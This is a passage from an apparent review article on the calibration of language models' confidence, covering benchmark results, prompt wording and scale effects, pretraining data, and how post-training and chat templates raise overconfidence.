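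For the last column, the researchers supplied the answers themselves, made nearly half of them false, and told each model that the answers were its own. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in these answers was 96%, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model from the same developer.

Michael and colleagues also designed a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Given a person's sex and current age, a model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables supply the true probability. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Psychologists have documented the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones in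 people since the 1970s, and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence responds too weakly to difficulty.

The strength of this effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues measured it as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is 1 if confidence stays the same as questions get harder and 0 if confidence falls as much as accuracy does. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, GPT-4o 0.604, Claude Sonnet 4 0.327 and DeepSeek-R1 0.053. The average was 0.168 for the five models that their developers market as reasoning models and 0.732 for the other six. Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, since 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed clear signs of using actual values from the life tables. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and still had a slope of only 0.180.

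*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced an extremely hard test of the same name, with 2,500 expert-level questions, because models had nearly mastered older tests. According to the test's official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question reached human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter.

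Such a filter by itself makes models look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.7, and a benchmark keeps only the 300 questions it got wrong. On those 300 its accuracy is zero, so its overconfidence gap is 0.7. The effect should be weaker for models released later, which were not used in the filtering. It should not disappear, because they probably share many mistakes with the models that were used. Errors in the answer key also increase measured overconfidence, because confident correct answers get marked wrong. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The organisers have since released a revised version of the test.

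The leaderboard's calibration error is a variant of ECE that squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The table combines figures from that article with some from an August 2025 version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, which covers the text-only questions. The last column gives the error each model would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

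| | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (text only) | 15.4 | 78 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (text only) | 14.0 | 78 | 86 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

The Chinese open-weight models (Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM) have much larger calibration errors than the three closed models at the top. They are also less accurate, which leaves more room for overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro has nearly the same calibration error as GPT-5 Pro, but its error is only 4 points lower than it would be if the model were always certain, while GPT-5 Pro's is 19 points lower. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index for leading models that includes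 miscalibration on this test as one of six components. A developer could therefore improve its safety ranking by making a model more accurate, even if the model stayed just as confident.

Accuracy does not fully explain these differences, because models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025, one entry had an accuracy of 21.6% and a calibration error of 72%, while another had an accuracy of 20.3% and an error of 34%. On the later board, an entry with 46.5% accuracy had an error of 20%, while one with 46.4% accuracy had an error of 51%. Han (2025) noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had much lower errors than their predecessors. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error.

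Recent models can also be underconfident. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, describes tests in which models attempted tasks that required reasoning and web searches, then estimated the chance that they had succeeded. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were underconfident. When GPT-5.4 gave itself a 25% chance, it had succeeded about 75% of the time.

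### Declining to answer

When a model is unsure, it can state a low confidence or refuse to answer, and which it does varies by developer. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused and gave low probabilities instead. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models refused more often, up to 18.7% of the time for GPT-5 Nano. Most refusals were on questions about words in books, and the usual reason was copyright rather than uncertainty. The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with confidence 0.25. Under this rule, a model that refused every question would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875 and beat five of the 15 models.

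Safety policies cause similar confusion. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and still scored 53%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93% when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

The benchmark AA-Omniscience makes abstaining part of the test. It covers facts from fields such as law, health and software engineering. As the company that runs it explains in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, correct answers raise a model's net score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions leave it unchanged. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. If $C$ is the percentage of correct answers and $W$ the percentage of wrong ones,

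$$\text{net score} = C - W, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{100 - C}.$$

Any two of these published figures are enough to calculate the rest. The table shows the results for three models, rounded. The GPT-5.5 figures come from an earlier version of the test, before Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
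|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 (earlier version) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 4%. On the previous version of the benchmark, the highest net scores were 44 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Claude Fable 5.1. Among Chinese open-weight models, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on that version, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. A model with only a billion parameters can hardly store many of these facts, so it presumably declined to answer nearly every question. A low hallucination rate may therefore reflect either good judgement about when to answer or a tendency to answer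 very few questions.

These patterns can change quickly. When the benchmark began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and the high rankings of OpenAI and xAI to accuracy. Less than a year later, an Anthropic model had the highest accuracy and Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates.

The models give no probabilities in this test, so it measures how readily they answer but not whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. With one point lost per error, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on about three quarters of the questions it answered, so its high hallucination rate is compatible with a sensible threshold for answering. Testing that would require its confidence on each question.

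### The wording and scale of the confidence question

A survey's result depends on how it asks for confidence, even when the questions are the same. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, on 42% of the questions, and was right on 85% of those. Meta's two Llama 4 models most often stated 90. Part of the difference between families is therefore a difference in which number they state most often, which a user could correct by remapping the scores.

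Changing the scale also changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang measured this separation relative to what each model's performance on the questions would allow, with 1 as the ideal. Replacing the 0–100 scale with a 0–20 scale raised the value from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A 0–5 scale was too coarse and did worse than either. On a 60–100 scale, the models still gave numbers near the top, even though the midpoint was now 80. The scale did not account for the differences between developers. GPT-5.2 led Gemini by 0.18 on the 0–100 scale and by 0.16 on the 0–20 scale.

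Gemini 3.1 Pro came fifth of six in Dai and Wang's survey, with an ECE of 0.15 against 0.08 for GPT-5.2. It did better in the survey by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, perhaps partly because their prompt explained what 25, 50 and 100 meant and gave 75 as an example, whereas Dai and Wang's described only the two ends of the scale. The questions also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the questions.

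Token confidence is even more sensitive to wording. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested five open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba on four datasets, for 20 model-dataset combinations. The researchers kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities. With only the question before the answer, token confidence averaged 0.149 and was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. With the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. A survey could therefore report the same answers as underconfident or overconfident, depending on the text it put before them.

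In eight of the 20 combinations, the change also reversed whether stated or token confidence had the lower ECE. The difference between their ECEs moved by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its average size of 0.304 after the bare question. Token confidence also became better at ranking answers, with its AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757 and overtaking stated confidence at 0.702.

The instruction mattered much more than the position of the word "Answer:". With the bare question, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.134 higher than that of token confidence. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply increased the difference to 0.153. Adding a request for a short guess put stated confidence 0.019 below token confidence, even though the request did not mention confidence. This complicates surveys, because each model family wraps the user's message in its own fixed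 text, so the same prompt appears within different text for different models.

### How much the developer's name explains

Knowing which developer made a model tells a user little about its calibration. Under a single protocol, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Brier scores of 0.103 and 0.367 for two Google models of the same generation, a gap many times the variation between runs. Anthropic's six models ranged from 0.103 to 0.251, while the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were within 0.014 of each other. OpenAI's five entries had a narrower range, 0.117 to 0.141, but all were versions of GPT-5, and three were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

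A survey also cannot explain the differences it finds. Two developers' models differ in size, pretraining data, post-training and reasoning all at once, and developers do not publish enough detail about their training methods to separate these influences. They also rarely release the base models behind their closed products, so outsiders cannot check whether a model was miscalibrated before post-training. Kirgis suspects that GPT-5.4 is so underconfident because OpenAI overcorrected for the overconfidence it saw in its earlier models. Rewarding cautious statements would produce that result, but longer reasoning or a different mix of training data could too.

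## Model series and training checkpoints: the effects of scale and pretraining data

Differences in calibration are easier to interpret within one developer's model series than across developers, especially if models of every size were trained on the same text. Some developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use these to measure how calibration changes during training while model size stays fixed.

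### Larger models and multiple-choice questions

The usual view is that calibration improves with scale, and Xia and colleagues cite six studies from 2021 to 2025 in support of it. One of these, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), found the improvement on multiple-choice questions. Larger models also tended to get better Brier scores in the survey by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, though Brier scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration.

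In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a series of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They measured token confidence on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

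On ordinary text, every model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. On names, accuracy and calibration both improved clearly with size. On MMLU, ECE fell with each increase in size even though all eight models did only slightly better than guessing. The larger models' confidence was lower and varied less, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that these models are more aware of their own limits. A simpler explanation is that a model that can't answer four-option questions is calibrated once it gives every answer a confidence of about 0.25, even if it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE would be low under either explanation, so it can't be used to decide between them.

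The trend also held in the OPT, FLAN-T5 and Llama 2 series, but the first LLaMA series had outliers.

Zhu and colleagues then measured the calibration of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at checkpoints during its training. On ordinary text, ECE dropped early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated long before it is good at the task. On MMLU, ECE fell while accuracy hardly changed, but ECE rose again at the last checkpoint. The researchers suggest overfitting as a possible cause, but the rise appears at only one checkpoint, and Pythia has no later ones to compare.

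### Sampled confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether scale affects the calibration of sampled confidence. Developers rarely publish how much data and computation they used, so the researchers took accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error for base models that answered directly.

The plot needs more careful interpretation for overconfident models because lower accuracy leaves more room for overconfidence, as on Humanity's Last Exam. A model that answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly can be overconfident by at most $1 - a$. This limit alone accounts for some of the improvement in calibration as accuracy rises, and it may account for part of the trend in other studies of scale. Apart from this effect, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error. Among underconfident models, the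 error fell only when accuracy came close to 100%, and they were not sure that this pattern was robust.

The result for base models is weaker than it sounds because nearly all of them had small calibration errors, which left little for scale to improve. Accuracy is also a rough proxy for scale, since a small model with good training data can be more accurate than a larger one. The exception noted earlier, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was among the smallest tested.

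### One family at three sizes

Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, compared the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which Meta pretrained separately on the same text. They fine-tuned each version for an inference task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and a paraphrase task (deciding whether two questions mean the same thing). The table gives average confidences. ECE and the Brier score are calculated from token confidence, and this version of the Brier score sums the errors over all the classes.

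| | Accuracy | Token confidence | ECE | Brier score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 70B | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 0.170 | 89.8% |
| Inference, 13B | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 0.190 | 98.7% |
| Inference, 7B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 0.220 | 99.0% |
| Paraphrase, 70B | 92.3% | 92.1% | 0.005 | 0.110 | 93.8% |
| Paraphrase, 13B | 89.1% | 90.7% | 0.017 | 0.160 | 98.8% |
| Paraphrase, 7B | 89.0% | 90.4% | 0.014 | 0.160 | 99.0% |

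The largest model had the worst ECE on inference and the best on paraphrase. The direction of the error changed as well. All three models were underconfident on inference, while the two smaller ones were slightly overconfident on paraphrase. (Rai and colleagues call the 70B model overconfident there too, but its average confidence was 0.2 points below its accuracy.)

They conclude that size and calibration have no consistent relationship. That is true of ECE, but a smaller model never has the better Brier score, because the larger model's extra accuracy outweighs its poorer calibration on inference. The contrast was starker in BERT, an older series of text models. On inference, the smallest version had an ECE 68% lower than the standard version's but a Brier score 81% higher, so choosing by ECE alone would select the least accurate model.

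In every row of the table, ECE is close to the difference between token confidence and accuracy. Nearly all of the error therefore comes from confidence being generally too high or too low, which temperature scaling could probably correct.

The calibration of stated confidence improved with size. The 7B and 13B models stated about 99% confidence on both tasks, roughly 10 to 14 points above their accuracy, while the 70B model's average was within 2 points of its accuracy. On the inference task, the 7B model had the best-calibrated token confidence of the three but the worst-calibrated stated confidence.

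### Why the studies disagree about scale

The three studies measured different things at different stages of training. Zhu and colleagues tested base models on an exam format that the smaller ones could barely follow, so those models had a lot of miscalibration that scale could reduce. Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt and asked for short answers. By their theory, calibration then requires only that a model can predict its own answers, and even most small models could apparently do that. Rai and colleagues measured calibration after fine-tuning all sizes with the same learning rate, and the fine-tuning may have affected token confidence more than pretraining did. A larger model will therefore probably have better-calibrated token confidence on multiple-choice questions, but we can infer little from its size about sampled confidence or about calibration after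 further training.

### Training past the lowest loss

Some image classifiers, unlike base language models, are badly overconfident, probably because their developers keep training after the held-out loss has started to rise. These developers have a reason to continue, because accuracy can improve while the loss gets worse. Suppose a classifier choosing between two labels is right 70% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.7. Its average loss is 0.611. With more training it reaches 75% accuracy, but its confidence rises to 0.95. The loss is now

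$$-0.75\ln 0.95 - 0.25\ln 0.05 \approx 0.787.$$

A developer who looks only at accuracy would keep the second version, whose overconfidence gap is 0.20 instead of zero.

Language models can get into the same state if a developer runs short of text and repeats it. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the loss on held-out text fell until about 9 to 14 passes over the data and then rose, with larger models reaching the minimum in fewer passes. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Its held-out loss rose while its benchmark accuracy kept improving. The suggested explanation is that repetition made the model overconfident on some passages, which increases the loss from errors without changing which option scores highest. That would match the image classifiers, but the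 evidence is loss and accuracy curves, not measured calibration error.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that pretraining for longer on fresh text can make a model perform worse after post-training, because fine-tuning it causes more forgetting. Calibration might suffer in the same way, but this result is about benchmark performance.

### Common and rare facts

How often a fact appears in the training text affects whether a model gets it right. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on trivia questions against the number of relevant documents in their pretraining data, and found that the models struggled with facts that few documents covered. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) also reports experimental evidence that removing the documents relevant to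 a fact before pretraining lowered accuracy on that fact.

The evidence on confidence is only correlational. A later survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that confidence does not fall proportionately as facts become rarer, so models are most overconfident where users are least able to check their answers.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, examined the wrong answers. They asked six post-trained models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. For each answer, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. They correlated this count with token confidence, controlling for how well known the subject and the answer each were.

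Among wrong answers, the correlation ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. A model might, for example, name a film's producer as its director and be confident because the two names often appear together. For birthplaces the correlation was close to zero, perhaps because very few articles mention both the player and the city. Larger models were no better in this respect. From the 7- to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.23 for films and from 0.22 to 0.24 for songs.

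Ni and colleagues also trained a small network to correct the confidences. Adding the article counts to its input raised AUROC from 0.84 to 0.88 and left ECE almost unchanged, at about 0.05. The counts therefore helped separate right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling the confidence alone could not do. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not prove that frequency causes overconfidence. They had no access to the models' training data and used Wikipedia as a proxy.

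### Languages with little training text

Comparing languages is another way to study the effect of pretraining data, which contain far more English than, say, Swahili. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, found miscalibration in languages with little available text and in those that differ most from English. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) reported that models of up to 7 billion parameters were poorly calibrated outside English. In four sets of results in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), average ECE was 0.27 to 0.39 for low-resource languages and 0.17 to 0.30 for high-resource ones. Accuracy was also 18 to 26 points lower in the low-resource languages, so confidence did not fall as much as accuracy.

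The wording of answers follows the same pattern. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested models on the same exam questions in several languages. When GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Across all the languages, strongly certain answers were wrong 39% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 49% for the 8-billion one. But each Llama model was about as accurate when it sounded unsure as when it sounded sure, so the larger one's advantage mostly reflects its higher accuracy.

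Languages differ in script and in similarity to English as well as in the amount of text available, and post-training also affects the results. According to *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language tested. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) comes closer to separating these causes by using translations of the same questions and controlled fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning on a little multilingual data improved calibration, but the runs also showed a floor on calibration error that depended on the base model. This suggests that pretraining is part of the cause, though base models differ in more than their data.

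### Tracing stated confidence to documents

A more direct approach is to look for the training documents that influence a model's stated confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, did this mainly for the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data. For each question, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence and the model's reply. To estimate a document's influence, they compared the change that training on it would make to the model with the change that would make the stated confidence more likely. The more closely the two changes matched, the higher the estimated influence. They then compared each document in the first group with each in the second and summarized the results as a ratio, which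 is above 1 if the document from the first group had more influence in most pairs.

The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B, but 0.78 for OLMo2-13B. The researchers infer that the 13B model may partly imitate how people express certainty, regardless of the question. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised the ratio in some models and lowered it in others, but it generally stayed on the same side of 1. The researchers take this as a hint that pretraining matters more.

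These results call for caution because the size comparison depends on a single 13B model, and the researchers estimated influence without retraining any model to check the estimates. The ratios also barely changed when they left the stated confidence out of the calculation (0.75, 1.41 and 1.17). They see this as robustness, but it could also mean that the method responds mostly to the question and the prompt, not to the confidence it is meant to explain.

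### Do data explain the differences between families?

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studied a different kind of calibration, which requires a model's own text to be as unpredictable to the model as human text is. It tested base models from four families and found that their own text became less predictable as it grew longer, a sign of accumulating errors.

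In their simplified account, an error begins when a model produces a rare token that it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, then after $m$ training tokens the chance of producing such a token is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is near 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data hardly helps. For the programming problems in the study, $\alpha$ is 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33.

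The measured exponents, which relate the error to model size, were roughly as predicted but differed between families. They were about 0 on text and −0.2 on code for Llama 2 and Pythia, and about −0.13 on text and −0.35 on code for the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. To reduce the error tenfold, a model would have to be about 700 times larger at an exponent of −0.35 and about 50 million times larger at −0.13. Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer families do better because their developers changed the data mixture, in particular by adding a late stage of cleaner and less varied text. They could not test this because only Pythia's training details are public, and they call for experiments with controlled mixtures.

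*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) shows what such an experiment could look like on a small scale by comparing models pretrained on artificial languages with and without labels describing each text. ECE fell during training in both cases, with no significant difference between them. But adding labels is a minor change compared with choosing between web pages, books and code.

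Model size does not account for the differences between families either. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked models whether their own answers were correct and used the probability of "True" as the confidence. On science questions, this ranked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers much better than token confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.886 against 0.555, but it did worse than token confidence for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. The two models differ in both pretraining data and post-training, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. No experiment appears to have pretrained otherwise identical models on different real-world mixtures and then compared their calibration, so pretraining data remain a plausible but untested cause of the differences between families.

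## Before-and-after comparisons: base models and their post-trained versions

A base model and the assistant its developer made from it have the same size and learned from the same pretraining text, so any difference in their calibration must come from post-training or from how researchers prompt each one.

### The first comparisons

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, when the prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because the models chose that option too rarely.

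In a short side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues measured token confidence in models that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models seemed badly miscalibrated, but temperature scaling with $T = 2.5$ largely corrected this on three evaluations. If that temperature exactly corrected the distortion on a two-option question, the distortion would have turned a confidence of 0.6 into 0.73 and one of 0.7 into 0.89. Because a single temperature worked, Anthropic's training seems to have multiplied the log-odds by a roughly constant factor instead of adding a constant to them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that temperature scaling cannot correct.

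In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues argue that the shift in calibration after RLHF varies, and they predict a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Temperature has little effect on how answers are worded. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still preferred confident phrases to hesitant ones at the highest temperature setting.

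OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison, two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. ECE rose to 0.074 after post-training, while average accuracy across a set of exams hardly changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%.

The diagrams include the probabilities of all four options, which makes the loss of calibration look smaller than it would for the chosen answer alone. If a model overstates the probability of its chosen option by $g$, it must understate the other three by $g$ in total, so the average error over the four is $2g/4$, or $g/2$. If all the error is of this kind, an ECE of 0.074 means the model overstates the probability of its chosen answers by about 0.15 on average.

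Even so, GPT-4's confidence was useful in some subjects. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on questions from the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when its average confidence was 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right 55% of the time at a similar confidence.

### Stated confidence as a substitute

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) first checked OpenAI's result on the base and chat versions of the open-weight model Llama 2 70B. They found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of this model's probabilities. They then tested whether users of post-trained models would do better to rely on stated confidence instead of these probabilities.

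They tested five models on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. To measure sampled confidence, they drew ten answers to each question. To measure stated confidence, they asked for either one guess with a probability or four guesses with a probability for each. The table shows ECE on the science questions.

| | Sampled confidence | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
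| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for several guesses helped far more than asking only for a number, perhaps because the model had to consider alternatives. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help.

Better calibration did not always bring better ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by discarding the least confident answers and computing the accuracy of the rest, averaged over all cut-offs. On trivia, Llama 2 scored 0.865 with sampled confidence but 0.793 with stated confidence and one guess, while Claude 1 scored 0.915 and 0.839. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did slightly better with stated confidence.

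Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was often less miscalibrated than sampled confidence in post-trained assistants. They did not measure stated confidence in base models, so their results do not show whether its calibration survives post-training.

### Six pairs from three developers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pairs of models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on MMLU. They separated the effect of training from that of the chat template, the fixed text that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only with the template and base models only without it, so either the training or the template could have caused the difference between them.

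The researchers tested each pair under three conditions. In the first, the base model received a plain question and completed the text after "Answer:". In the second, the post-trained model received the same plain text, and in the third, it received the question in its chat template. In all three conditions, the researchers read the probabilities of the letters A to D. The table shows ECE for each condition and accuracy for the third. The last column gives the ECE the model would have at that accuracy if it were certain of every answer.

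| | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template | Accuracy, with template | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 69.1% | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 79.3% | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 73.0% | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 83.2% | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 58.1% | 0.419 |
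| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 74.5% | 0.255 |

Post-training raised ECE in all six pairs, by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027, about a sixth of the total increase.

The families were similarly calibrated before post-training and diverged after it. The base models' ECEs ranged from 0.040 to 0.103, and those of the post-trained models with the template from 0.109 to 0.421. Part of the range among the post-trained models reflects accuracy, since the smaller models make more mistakes to be overconfident about. The last column helps to separate this effect by comparing each model's calibration error with that of a model that is always certain. The proportion was slightly over half for the two Llama models, 82% to 89% for the Qwen models, and practically 100% for the Gemma models. By this measure, models of different sizes from one family resemble each other more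 than they resemble models from other families.

The Brier scores show a similar pattern. All six base models scored better than they would have by giving every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy. After post-training and with the template, only the Llama models still did. The gain in accuracy, 4.8 percentage points on average, did not make up for the loss of calibration in any pair.

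Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues probably tested 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, since 15 of the 18 accuracies they report are multiples of 1/285 to two decimal places. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of a few hundredths, and the differences among the base models may be mostly noise. The increases for Qwen3 4B and both Gemma models are too large to be mostly noise.

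The ECE seems to cover only the chosen answer. The researchers describe it as including all four options, as in OpenAI's diagrams, but Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.416 is too high for that. At 58% accuracy, with four probabilities that sum to 1, the score could not exceed about 0.32. The comparison with a model that is always certain therefore assumes that only the chosen answer counts.

### Answers presented as the model's own

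Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that assistants are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own turn of the conversation. To test this, they placed each of the four options, one at a time, in either the assistant's reply or the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a stated phrase from "very low" to "very high".

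Across the six models, confidence averaged 16 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn when measured by the probability of "True", 18 points higher when stated as a percentage and 27 points higher when stated as a phrase. The table shows the average ECE, this time explicitly over all four options.

| | Probability of "True" | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
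| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained, no template | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Post-trained, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer to the user's turn requires no training, so users can do it even with a closed model. This change made stated confidence phrases better calibrated than in the base models, but the probability of "True" still had twice the base models' error.

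This test favours any change that lowers confidence, because three of the four options are always wrong. The models' confidences in the four options summed to 198–315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn and 135–243% when they were in the user's. The researchers found no clear separation between correct and incorrect answers, so moving the answers to the user's turn seems mainly to lower confidence in correct and incorrect answers alike.

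They addressed part of this concern by repeating the test with single answers to school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without options. Average ECE was still 0.06 to 0.18 higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The closed model GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency on MMLU, with confidence 8 to 22 points higher in its own answers. However, the remedy suits overconfident models. It would presumably worsen the calibration of a model such as GPT-5.4, which was underconfident in Kirgis's tests.

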